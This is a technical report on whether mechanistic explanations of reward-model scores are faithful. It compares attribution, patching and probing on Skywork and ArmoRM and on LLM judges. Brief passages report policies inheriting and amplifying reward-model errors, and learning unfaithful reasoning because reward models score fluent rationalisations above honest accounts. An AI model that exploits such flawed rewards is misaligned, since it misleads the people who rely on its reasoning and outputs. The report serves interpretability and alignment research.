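# Faithfulness of mechanistic explanations in reward models

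## Reward models and what it means to explain a score by its causes

A reward model is a language model with a new output layer that gives a single number, the score, for a prompt and a response to it. The score is a proxy for human preference, so responses that people would like more should score higher. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. In RLHF, a language model called the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

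Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations that produce a neural network's output. For a reward model, it aims at explanations such as "this response scored well because certain neurons in the middle layers respond to a polite tone". Such an explanation is faithful if the parts it names are the ones that produce the score. Researchers can show this only by intervening, which means changing those parts and measuring the effect on the score. Intervention is necessary because a part can correlate with the score without affecting it. For example, if long responses tend to score well, anything in the network that tracks length will rise and fall with the score.

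Nadaf (2026) introduced a software library for mechanistic work on reward models in *reward-lens*, and described behavioural tests of these models as plentiful and mechanistic ones as almost non-existent. The standard mechanistic tools are designed for networks that output a probability for every entry in a vocabulary, whereas a reward model outputs a single number.

### How a reward model gets its score

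The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the default construction. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that turns its last internal vector into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and add a linear layer with one output. For a prompt x and a response y the score is

r(x, y) = w·h + b

where h is the network's final vector at the last token of the response, w is a vector of the same length that training sets, and b is a constant. The vector w is the reward direction. Only the part of h that lies along w counts towards the score, and a change to h at right angles to w leaves the score where it was.

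*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that standard practice uses only the output at the last token, in both training and use. That token is usually an end-of-sequence marker. Information in a response can therefore affect its score only if it reaches that position before the final layer. For this reason, *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) treats h at the end token as the model's "preference representation".

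The training data are preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, one of them labelled as preferred by human annotators or by another language model. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that the first response is the preferred one:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled choice. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

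Two consequences of this loss matter later. Only differences enter it, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and the zero point of a reward model has no meaning. The other concerns what w learns. Write Δr for the preferred response's lead. Each training step then moves w in proportion to

(1 − σ(Δr)) · (h₁ − h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the final vectors of the preferred and the rejected response. The weight in front is small for pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls a form of implicit hard-example mining. It is 0.5 for a tie and approaches 1 for pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. The second factor is simply whatever separates the two final vectors. Suppose that annotators preferred the more accurate response each time and that the accurate response also happened to be longer. Then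 h₁ − h₂ contains both properties, and nothing in the loss tells w which of them the annotators cared about.

Such errors pass to the policy during RLHF, because training uses the score instead of human preferences and favors any response that scores highly, including those that do so by mistake. According to Nadaf, the policy inherits the wrong preferences and often amplifies them. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, measured a related effect with a judge, an ordinary language model prompted to compare or rate responses in words or digits. They had a judge label preference pairs from a benchmark on which the more polished answer is the worse one, and its accuracy was 0.53, little better than chance. A small policy trained directly on those labels scored 0.463 on held-out pairs, below chance, while the same policy trained on human labels scored 0.825. The test set had only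 80 items, and a larger policy did better on the same bad labels (0.625), so the size of the damage is uncertain.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes reward models that score fluent rationalisations above honest accounts of how a model reached its answer, so the trained models come to favour unfaithful reasoning. In that paper, "faithful" describes the policy's written reasoning, whereas in this report it describes a researcher's explanation of a score.

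### Reading contributions off the final vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions. An attention module moves information between token positions and adds the result; then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position on its own and adds its result. Unrolled over all layers, the final vector is a plain sum:

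h = embedding + attn₁ + mlp₁ + attn₂ + mlp₂ + …

Any unit that researchers can change separately counts as a component: a whole attention or MLP layer, a single attention head, or a neuron.

Since the score is linear in h, the sum passes through the dot product, and each component gets its own share:

r = w·embedding + Σ (w·attn + w·mlp) + b

The term w·attn or w·mlp is that layer's direct attribution, the amount it writes directly along the reward direction. For a model with 32 layers, the decomposition has 65 terms. Together with b, they should add up to the model's own score, and Nadaf uses this to check the software. For a preference pair, one takes the difference in each term between the two responses, and b cancels. The method takes little compute because it needs only an ordinary, unaltered run of the network. The same algebra applies to sparse features, the directions into which a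 sparse autoencoder splits an activation.

Transformers rescale the final vector (layer normalisation) before passing it to the output layer. For one fixed input, as Barez and colleagues explain, this is a constant rescaling that can be folded into the neighbouring weights, so the shares still describe that run. But the scale depends on the whole vector, so removing one component changes the scale for all the others, an effect the sum does not show.

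A larger limitation is that direct attribution, by definition, omits a component's indirect effect, which is its influence on the score through later components. A component can affect the score without writing along w at all, if a later component reads its output and uses it to write along w. The last-token rule makes this common, because a head that acts only at earlier tokens has a direct attribution of exactly zero, even if the score depends heavily on the information it gathers there.

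### Changing the network and measuring the score

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for every component shows where in the model the difference between the two prompts affects the output.

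Copying activations between two runs tests different things depending on the direction of the copy. The clean run uses an input that shows the behaviour, and the corrupted run uses a contrasting input. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) tests necessity, meaning whether the behaviour breaks without the component's normal value. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) tests sufficiency, meaning whether that one value restores the behaviour. For reward models, a preference pair supplies both inputs, with the preferred response as the clean one and the rejected response as the corrupted one.

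Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. If the output needs components P and Q together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one restores nothing because the other still holds its corrupted value. If either P or Q alone is enough, noising just one does nothing, while denoising just one restores the output. A researcher who runs only one of the tests will therefore miss one of these kinds of component.

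To put a size on the result, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, use a ratio that they call faithfulness. Carried over from their token scores to a reward model, it reads

(r_patched − r_corrupted) / (r_clean − r_corrupted)

so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means that it restored the full difference. A ratio of differences suits reward models, whose zero point is arbitrary. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as one minus the performance after removal divided by the original performance. On raw scores that number would change if someone added 10 to every score, so it too needs the gap between two responses as its input.

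The components that patching finds also depend on how the two inputs differ. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would find the components that track the language of the prompt, and patching from the Louvre prompt finds those that track the landmark. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise says that patching is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way. Ordinary preference pairs rarely differ this way. One response may be longer, more polite and more correct than the other, and a component whose patch changes the score could be responding to any of these differences.

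Ablation switches off a component by replacing its activation with zero (zero ablation) or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Both methods can push the network into states that no real input produces. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measures how far each method moves an activation relative to its normal range. The result of an ablation thus depends on the replacement value as well as on the component.

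### Decodable, influential, used

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse when saying that a model "knows" or "relies on" something. They stated these claims for judges, but the same wording applies to reward models.

A preference, or any other property, is decodable if it can be predicted from an activation. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. A probe can score well for the wrong reasons, so its score needs controls. Barez and colleagues recommend subtracting the same probe's accuracy on random labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram also remove the influence of surface features such as length before training their probes.

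An activation has causal influence if changing it changes the output, which can be tested by patching, ablation or steering (adding a chosen vector to an activation). Decoding a variable from an activation does not establish causal influence. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read the nesting depth of a bracket sequence from the activations of small transformers (two layers and one head each), yet ablating the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect. Cutting a single attention connection that carried another variable, the identity of the bracket to be closed next, made performance collapse. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a similar difference between decodability and causal effect in a conversational model. A conversation partner's expertise was easiest to decode at layer 8 but had no causal effect there,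 while injecting the same activation difference past the middle of the network recovered most of the effect. That evidence comes from one model and 28 base conversations.

A failed probe also doesn't prove that a site is unimportant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. Patching some middle-layer tokens flipped the prediction, even though probes recovered little from them. Probes could read accurate counts from some final-layer tokens, but those tokens no longer affected the prediction.

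The strongest claim is causal use, meaning that the model used the information to reach its output on the unaltered input. Neither a probe nor a single intervention settles whether it did. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites work in which patching a subspace changed the output through a parallel pathway that was dormant in normal operation and so had played no part in the original answer. Conversely, Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output after erasing some information does not show that the information was unused, since a redundant copy may have preserved the result.

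To show that a model uses information, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls for a selective test that removes or changes only that information and checks whether later computation changes as expected. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a fuller pattern of evidence for a circuit, a small set of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. Patching the circuit restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used to find the circuit. Such evidence rules out some alternative explanations, but not all of them. Mukherjee and Sitaram say their experiments establish decodability and influence, but they leave open whether the model uses the information.

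### A worked example

Three components are enough to distinguish these properties. Suppose a reward model has no layer normalisation and b = 0, and a response's length registers as x = 2.

- A writes x = 2 into the residual stream along a direction orthogonal to w.
- B reads x and writes 3x = 6 along w.
- C is a backup. It reads both x and B's output, and writes 3x minus B's output along w, here 6 − 6 = 0.

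The score is 0 + 6 + 0 = 6. Direct attribution assigns 0 to A, 6 to B and 0 to C, which suggests that B alone explains the score.

Ablation sets each component's output to zero, one at a time. Without A, x is 0, so B writes 0, C writes 0 − 0 = 0, and the score falls by 6. Without B, C has nothing to subtract and writes 6, so the score stays at 6. Removing C changes nothing because C was already writing 0. The ablation effects of A, B and C are therefore 6, 0 and 0. Denoising starts from a second response, with x = 0 and a score of 0, and copies in activations from the first.

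| Activation changed | Length readable from it | Direct attribution | Score lost by ablation | Score regained by denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | yes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C together | yes | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A and B both represent length. A is necessary but contributes nothing to the score directly, while B supplies the entire score directly but is not necessary. Information can also be represented without affecting the score. After B and C have run, the final vector still contains x = 2, which a probe would read perfectly, but deleting it there changes nothing because its direction is orthogonal to w.

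B is also the component for which influence and use differ. The 6 points came through B in the unaltered run, so B was used, though ablating it alone would suggest that it did not matter. Ablating B and C together reveals the dependence. The zero for B in the last column has a different cause: with x = 0, C writes 0 − 6 = −6, which cancels the patched value. If C could only add to the score, all the ablation results would be the same, but denoising B would restore the full 6.

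Real networks contain components that behave like C, though less exactly. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that work at about 70% of the lost contribution. If C made up for 70% of the loss, removing B would lower the score by 1.8, so B would look small instead of irrelevant. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect with single attention heads too, across ordinary text, and describes it as imperfect and noisy. These studies concern models that predict text. A reward model is built from such a model, so there is good reason to expect backups in it, though that is an inference.

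Barez and colleagues propose testing an attribution method directly by correlating the importance it assigns with the effect measured by intervention. For A, B and C, direct attribution gives 0, 6 and 0, while single ablation gives 6, 0 and 0, so their correlation is −0.5. Nadaf compared attribution with patching in two open reward models and also found correlations that were negative on average.

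## Two open reward models: attribution compared with patching

Nadaf's comparison, published in April 2026, used two open reward models. Both have 32 layers and are built on 8-billion-parameter language models from Meta's Llama 3 family. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork for short) has the standard output layer, which produces a single number. ArmoRM rates each response on 19 objectives and then combines the ratings. The preference pairs came from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, with 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

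### How ArmoRM combines 19 ratings

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM because a single score does not show whether a response did well for being helpful or for being long. They froze the network of an existing single-score reward model and fitted a linear layer with 19 outputs to ratings from eight datasets. Each output predicts one rating, such as correctness, verbosity, safety or code readability. A small network called the gate takes the final vector at the last token of the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights that sum to one, so safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on an arithmetic problem.

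Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, and non-negative weights cannot cancel that. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple λᵢ of the verbosity rating from each rating, choosing λᵢ so that the corrected rating no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. The score is

r(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) · (rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity)

where gᵢ(x) is the gate's weight for objective i. ArmoRM reached 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the single-score model that supplied its frozen network.

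Each rating rᵢ is linear in the final vector h, with its own direction wᵢ. Collecting the terms gives a reward direction for each prompt:

w(x) = Σ gᵢ(x) · (wᵢ − λᵢ w_verbosity)

The gate depends only on the prompt, so both responses in a preference pair have the same w(x), and attribution along w(x) would be as exact for ArmoRM as for Skywork. Nadaf instead used the plain average of the 19 directions, because the gate's weights vary by prompt and no single direction fits every prompt.

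The average can differ a lot from w(x). On the model's download page, Wang and colleagues give the largest coefficients for one prompt, a request for synonyms of "beautiful". They are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for following instructions. The average gives every objective 1/19, or about 0.053, so it rewards verbosity on a prompt where ArmoRM penalises it. (The largest weight went to code complexity on a question with no code in it, so the objectives' names are a poor guide to what the score depends on.)

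### Reading the score layer by layer

Nadaf also takes the dot product of w with the residual stream at the last token after each earlier layer. He calls this method the Reward Lens, named after the logit lens, a similar tool for text-predicting models. For a preference pair, the method gives the preferred response's lead at each layer. Nadaf defines the "crystallisation depth" as the fraction of the way through the network at which this lead first reaches half of its final value.

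| Category | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final lead | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

The depths are means over pairs, with standard deviations, and the leads are mean sizes in each model's own units. On Skywork, the preference forms at about layer 29 of 32 in every category. Nadaf thinks this suggests that one mechanism assembles the preference near the output, and attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its 19 objectives and gate.

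The explanation for ArmoRM is doubtful. Wang and colleagues trained only the parts after the final layer, so all 32 layers come from a single-score reward model and were never trained on the 19 objectives. The difference from Skywork must come from the two underlying networks or from the direction along which Nadaf read them. The size of the leads may matter too. ArmoRM's depths increase with its final leads: 0.64 for a lead of 0.02, 0.68 for 0.05, 0.73 for 0.08 and 0.78 for 0.10. When the final lead is close to zero, a small fluctuation in an early layer can exceed half of it. With four categories, this is only suggestive.

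The lens also adds less to attribution than it seems to, because its curve is a running total of the direct attributions. Its value after layer 10, for example, is the sum of what the embedding and the layers through 10 have written along w. A late depth on the lens curve and large attributions in late layers are therefore the same finding. Neither shows that the network lacks the preference earlier, because earlier layers may carry it in directions orthogonal to w.

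Nadaf found that the two models' lens curves correlate at 0.81 to 0.85 on a representative pair. The models are not independent, however. Skywork reports that it used ArmoRM's scores to choose part of its model's training data.

### Attribution points to the last MLPs

Nadaf ranked the components for each pair by the size of their direct attribution, then counted how many pairs had each component in the top ten. The MLP of layer 31, the last layer, was in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of the three large categories, on both models. On Skywork, the MLPs of layers 28 to 30 were next, with 186 to 197 pairs. On ArmoRM, the next most frequent components were more varied. The MLP of layer 30 appeared for 139 helpfulness pairs, and the MLP of layer 12 for 139 safety pairs.

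Skywork's top ten components are nearly the same whatever the pair is about. Nadaf measured the overlap between two categories' top tens as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two lists. The overlap was 0.82 to 1.00 on Skywork, so at least nine of the ten were the same. On ArmoRM it was 0.43 to 0.67, or six to eight of the ten. Nadaf concludes that Skywork uses the same circuit for every kind of preference. That goes beyond the evidence, because a component that writes a large amount along w for any response would also be in every top ten.

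The final rescaling also qualifies the exactness of the sum. In Llama models it multiplies each entry of the final vector by a learned factor and divides by the vector's overall size. Nadaf's appendix explains that the lens leaves this step out, while the model's own score includes it. The exact share of a component c is

(w ∘ γ) · c / s

where γ holds the learned factors, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and s is the size of the final vector. Leaving out s changes all the shares of one response by the same factor and keeps their order. Leaving out γ changes the direction itself, and so can change the order.

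### Adding concepts to the final vector

Nadaf also tested six concepts: agreement, verbosity, helpfulness, formality, confidence and hedging. For each concept, the software takes pairs of texts that differ in it, averages the difference between their activations, and scales the result to length 1. It then adds increasing multiples of this vector to the residual stream and records the score. On Skywork, the score changed linearly with the multiple, with a slope of 1.002 for agreement and 0.711 for hedging. Nadaf takes this linearity as a strong signal that the network represents the concept as a direction.

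By default, though, the software adds the vector after the final layer, where only the rescaling and the dot product remain. Adding any vector there, even a random one, must change the score linearly, by about α times w·v. Nadaf's numbers fit this. Dividing each Skywork slope by the cosine similarity between v and w gives 2.95, 2.82, 2.92, 2.87, 2.93 and 2.90, a nearly constant ratio. The intervention therefore gives the same information as the dot product. For ArmoRM, the ratio ranges from 0.05 to 0.10, as expected if the score changed along the gated direction w(x) while Nadaf measured similarity to the average direction.

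The confidence and hedging vectors both have a positive similarity to Skywork's reward direction (0.261 and 0.245). Since the two concepts are opposites, both vectors probably contain something else that the example texts had in common. A behavioural test also contradicts the confidence result. Nadaf compared the scores of paired responses with the same content in a hedged and an authoritative tone. Skywork scored the authoritative version about two standard deviations lower, while ArmoRM preferred it by a similar margin. The test had only two pairs, and Nadaf describes such results as directional. Nadaf proposes removing unwanted concepts from the reward direction, but has not tried it.

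### Patching points to earlier layers

Patching is the only one of Nadaf's tests that changes the computation inside the network and lets later layers respond. For each model, Nadaf took the first preference pair in each of the three large categories, ran a noising patch from the rejected response into the preferred one on each of the 64 components (the attention and MLP layers of the 32 blocks), and measured how far the score fell. Nadaf then ranked the components by the size of this effect and by the size of their attribution, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

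| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (p = 0.0002) | −0.282 (p = 0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (p = 0.042) | +0.125 (p = 0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (p = 0.598) | +0.075 (p = 0.556) |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Attribution and patching differ most clearly on the helpfulness pair for Skywork. Attribution ranks the MLPs of layers 31, 30 and 29 highest, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points of score. Patching ranks the MLP of layer 0 (30.31), the MLP of layer 1 (11.53) and the attention layer of layer 0 (6.09) highest, while the late MLPs have effects near zero. On the correctness pair, the largest patching effects come from attention layers 11, 9 and 14, at 15.75, 13.94 and 13.03.

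The comparison uses only six runs, one pair for each combination of category and model. Nadaf acknowledges this and advises reading the individual correlations as point estimates, but considers the general conclusion robust because it holds across the six combinations. Compute time is a likely reason for the small sample. Patching all 64 components for one pair takes about 30 minutes on a data-centre GPU, so 200 pairs would take 100 hours.

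The p-values do not make up for the missing pairs, because they describe 64 components on one example and treat the components as independent, although each layer works on the output of those before it. On the library's download page, Nadaf describes the correlations as "never positive". That is true of the two means, but two of ArmoRM's three pairs gave small positive values. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the sizes and not just the ranks, was +0.42. Nadaf attributes the difference to single extreme components. With a much larger sample of 41 judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram found a weak positive correlation of 0.31 between attribution and causal effect.

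### Compensation cannot explain the last MLP

Nadaf explains the disagreement by redundancy. In this account, the network can work without a late MLP because parallel paths compensate for it, as backup component C does in the worked example above, whereas no later component can replace what an early layer supplies. This explanation is reasonable for most of the network but fails for the component ranked highest by attribution.

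Compensation needs a later component that reacts to the change. After the MLP of layer 31 there is none, only the rescaling and the dot product with w. Let m be this MLP's output at the last token of the preferred response and m* its output at the last token of the rejected one. Apart from the rescaling, replacing m with m* lowers the score by

w·m − w·m*

This is also, by definition, the MLP's direct attribution for the pair, so attribution and patching must give nearly the same number for the last MLP, whatever the network has learned. If the 5.60 is the difference between the two responses, the patch should have lowered the score by roughly 5.60.

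Rescaling can offset part of an effect, because a change in the final vector also changes its size s. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that, for attention heads in text-predicting models, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. At that rate, about 3.9 of the 5.60 points would remain. The share varied, and in one model zeroing a head in the last attention layer sometimes strengthened the prediction that the head supported. But a noising patch puts in an ordinary output of the same MLP, so the size of the final vector should change less than when a component is removed.

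So something else must cause the near-zero effect. Nadaf's appendices on attribution and patching suggest that the two methods may measure different things or that the patch may copy activations incorrectly. The reasoning below is based on the architecture and Nadaf's description of the code, and nobody has confirmed it by rerunning the six pairs.

Attribution may have measured how much each component adds to one response's score, while patching measured the difference between the two responses. The software returns each component's contribution to the preferred response, its contribution to the rejected response, and the difference. Suppose the last MLP adds 5.60 to the preferred response's score and 5.50 to the rejected response's. Its contribution to the preferred response is 5.60, but exchanging the outputs changes the score by only 0.10, and both measurements would be correct. Nadaf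 ranks components by the size of their "contribution" without specifying which of the three numbers that means. The same MLPs always appear in Skywork's top tens, which fits a ranking by contribution to a single response.

The lens results count against this as a full explanation. They measure differences between responses, and on a typical Skywork pair more than half of the final lead appears from about the 29th layer onwards. The mean lead on helpfulness is 6.4, so the last few layers must contribute more than 3 points of it. Unless the first helpfulness pair is unusual, patching those layers should have had a visible effect.

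### A patch that may miss the last token

The two responses in a pair rarely have the same length. Nadaf's patch copies activations position by position from the start of the text and stops where the shorter text ends. Nadaf calls this "the right thing" for pairs that share a prompt. But the model processes text from left to right, so its activations on the shared prompt are the same in both runs, and copying them changes nothing. All the effect comes from the response, where word 40 of one answer receives the activation of word 40 of the other.

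If the preferred text has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the patch overwrites positions 1 to 200. The model takes its score from position 300, where the component keeps its original output. Patching the last attention layer or the last MLP therefore has exactly zero effect, because no later attention layer can carry the change to position 300. After the MLP of layer 30, only one attention layer remains to carry the change, so the effect is probably small. Earlier components have more attention layers after them to carry the change to the final token.

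This would produce the pattern that Nadaf found on the helpfulness pair, with late MLPs near zero and the first layers ranked highest, even in a network with no redundancy. If the preferred text is the shorter one, its last token receives an activation from the middle of the rejected response, which makes the result wrong in a different way. The two last tokens line up only when both texts have the same length. Nadaf does not give the lengths of the six pairs.

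Using pairs of equal length, aligning the responses from the end, or patching the last token on its own would settle the matter. The last MLP then provides a check, since any large gap between its patch effect and its attribution difference points to a measurement error.

The large effects in the early layers are suspect for another reason. If a patch replaced the whole computation with that of the rejected response, the score would fall by exactly the gap between the two responses' scores. The mean gap on Skywork's helpfulness pairs is 6.4, but patching the first MLP lowered the score by 30.31, almost five times as much. The three attention layers on the correctness pair each had an effect of about three times the mean gap there. These results suggest that the later layers processed the patched run as if it were damaged text, worse than either response.

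The gap for the pairs that Nadaf patched might have been unusually large. In an example published by Skywork, a correct and an incorrect answer to a question about apples score 13.69 and −9.19, a gap of 22.9. An effect of 30.31 is still about a third larger than that gap.

The damage could arise because, at each position of the response, the residual stream after the patch contains the embedding of one word and the first MLP's output for an unrelated word. No real text produces this combination, and every later layer receives it. A large effect then shows that the network depends on a consistent early signal, as it would for almost any task, but reveals little about how the model judges helpfulness.

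### Activations outside the normal range

Patching can create states of this kind in any network, and Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied when this matters in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They begin with a geometric argument. Suppose a network's normal activations are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius 1. Patching the first number of the activation (1, 0) into the activation (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Each number is normal, but the network never produces the two together. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem.

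They also measured the effect in language models for three common interventions: adding the average difference between two classes of activation, replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and swapping a learned subspace between two runs. In each case, the altered activations were further from normal activations than normal activations were from one another.

Whether this does harm depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. A change is harmless to many claims if it has no effect on the later layers, just as a change orthogonal to w has no effect on the output layer. The dangerous kind, which Grant and colleagues call pernicious, activates a pathway that is inactive on real inputs. They construct a small example network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero. Real inputs of class A activate either unit 1 or unit 2,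 real inputs of class B activate none, and unit 3 is always inactive. Adding the average difference between the classes to the hidden activations of one class B input raises the sum from 0 to 0.5, so the network now classifies it as A. Units 1 and 2 are still at zero and the whole 0.5 comes from unit 3, yet the experimenter would conclude that the added direction encodes the class. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered activation back into the range of real class A activations, the effect disappeared.

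Such a change can also go unnoticed if the patch is tested in only one context. In an extended version of the network, the same patch gives the expected answer in one context and a wrong one in another, because the unusual activation moves the network closer to a different decision. Detecting every case would require testing all contexts, which is infeasible, so Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their interventions move activations and test those interventions in several contexts.

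Nadaf built a safeguard on this work. The software first records each component's activations on ordinary texts and computes their mean μ and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how the entries vary together. For a patched activation a, it then computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a lies from the mean relative to the normal spread in that direction:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

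The software flags an activation if D is above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is below 10% of the original gap between the responses, and pernicious otherwise. The reliability score is the share of components without a pernicious patch, and the software warns if it is below 0.7.

The threshold looks too low for vectors of this size. In one dimension, a distance of 2 means two standard deviations from the mean, which is fairly rare. But the squared distance adds up contributions from every dimension, and for normally distributed activations its average equals the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary activation has a D of about 64, so the code will flag everything unless it rescales the distance. Estimating Σ also takes more than 4,096 recorded activations, because otherwise the matrix has no inverse.

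If every component exceeds the threshold, the label depends only on the size of the effect, so components that matter to the score count as pernicious and the rest as harmless. Grant and colleagues define the distinction by the pathway through which a change acts, which cannot be determined from the size of its effect. They also state that they have no principled way to classify divergence as harmful for an arbitrary claim. Nadaf's summary, that a non-trivial share of large patch effects are spurious, is stronger than Grant and colleagues' evidence. They showed that unusual activations are common and that harm is possible, but did not count how many published effects are spurious.

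Even with a corrected threshold, the check would probably not catch the problem with the first MLP. The patch inserts an output that the same MLP computed on the rejected response, so its distance from that MLP's normal outputs should be unremarkable. The output is abnormal only in combination with the embedding of a different word, just as the coordinates in the disc example were normal separately but not together. A check on the residual stream after the patch would be more likely to catch this. The distance to a component's own outputs is more useful for zero ablation, where the inserted value does not come from a real run.

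Grant and colleagues proposed a different remedy for interventions that exchange a learned subspace. While the method learns which subspace to exchange, an extra training term pulls each altered activation towards the average of real activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the distance between altered and real activations without lowering the intervention's accuracy. They caution that a smaller distance reduces the risk of activating silent pathways but does not eliminate it. The remedy does not carry over directly to Nadaf's patches, which copy whole layer outputs without any training. Nadaf does not report distances for the six patched pairs.

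## Forty-one judges and five reward models: what can be read and what has effect

In September 2026, five months after Nadaf's comparison, Mukherjee and Sitaram of Microsoft Research published a much larger one. It covered 64 open models with 0.36 billion to 405 billion parameters: 50 judges, nine reward models and five very large models used only for checks. They intervened on five of the reward models and on the 41 judges whose layers they could reach within their memory budget. The nine reward models include Skywork and ArmoRM, but Mukherjee and Sitaram do not say which five they intervened on. Most of their results therefore come from judges, which read two answers in one prompt and reply with a verdict such as "A" or "B".

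### Where judges do worse than chance

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 answer pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong answer tends to be more polished. For 134 of these, a weak model answered the instruction, and the wrong answer was a stronger source's reply to a similar but different instruction. Zeng and colleagues then showed candidate pairs to four judges based on ChatGPT, in both orders, and discarded a pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. The labels are reliable, with 94% agreement among expert annotators. But the remaining pairs are ones that those judges often got wrong, so the way the benchmark was built accounts for part of any low score.

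Mukherjee and Sitaram showed each adversarial pair to 50 judges in both orders and averaged the results. The verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. With only one order they matched 48.3% of the time, so averaging made the judges slightly worse. They explain that a bias towards one position had partly hidden a bias towards longer answers. A rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 79.9% of these pairs. On an easier set, the same judges had a median accuracy of 89%.

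They then trained probes on the activations at the token position where the judge is about to give its verdict, without changing the judge. One probe receives a single number per layer, the verdict that the layer's vector would produce if it went straight to the output layer. This probe has 41 parameters for a judge with 40 layers. It reached 0.758 on average. Another probe receives the residual stream, compressed to 48 numbers, and reached 0.846. Both figures are cross-validated, so no probe was tested on pairs it had trained on.

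### Is the probe only measuring length?

A probe could reach 0.799 on this benchmark by learning to prefer the shorter answer. To test for this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features of each pair, including length, position and formatting. They used regression to remove the part of the probe's input that these features predict, then trained the probe on the remainder. Its accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.686. The same procedure with randomly shuffled labels gave 0.507, so the probe's accuracy does not come merely from having many inputs to fit. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 0.684 and the verdict 0.482.

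A little over half of the probe's lead over chance therefore survives the controls. Mukherjee and Sitaram call what survives a "surface-controlled preference signal" and note that they controlled only for the features they measured. LLMBar contains at least one other cue. In many of its adversarial pairs, a weaker model wrote the right answer and a stronger one wrote the wrong answer, so a probe could do well by recognising the weaker model's style. Nobody has tested this, but it is consistent with the transfer results. A probe trained on LLMBar lowered accuracy by 0.29 when applied to another benchmark, RewardBench 2. Probes trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth beat the verdict in only one of eight cases.

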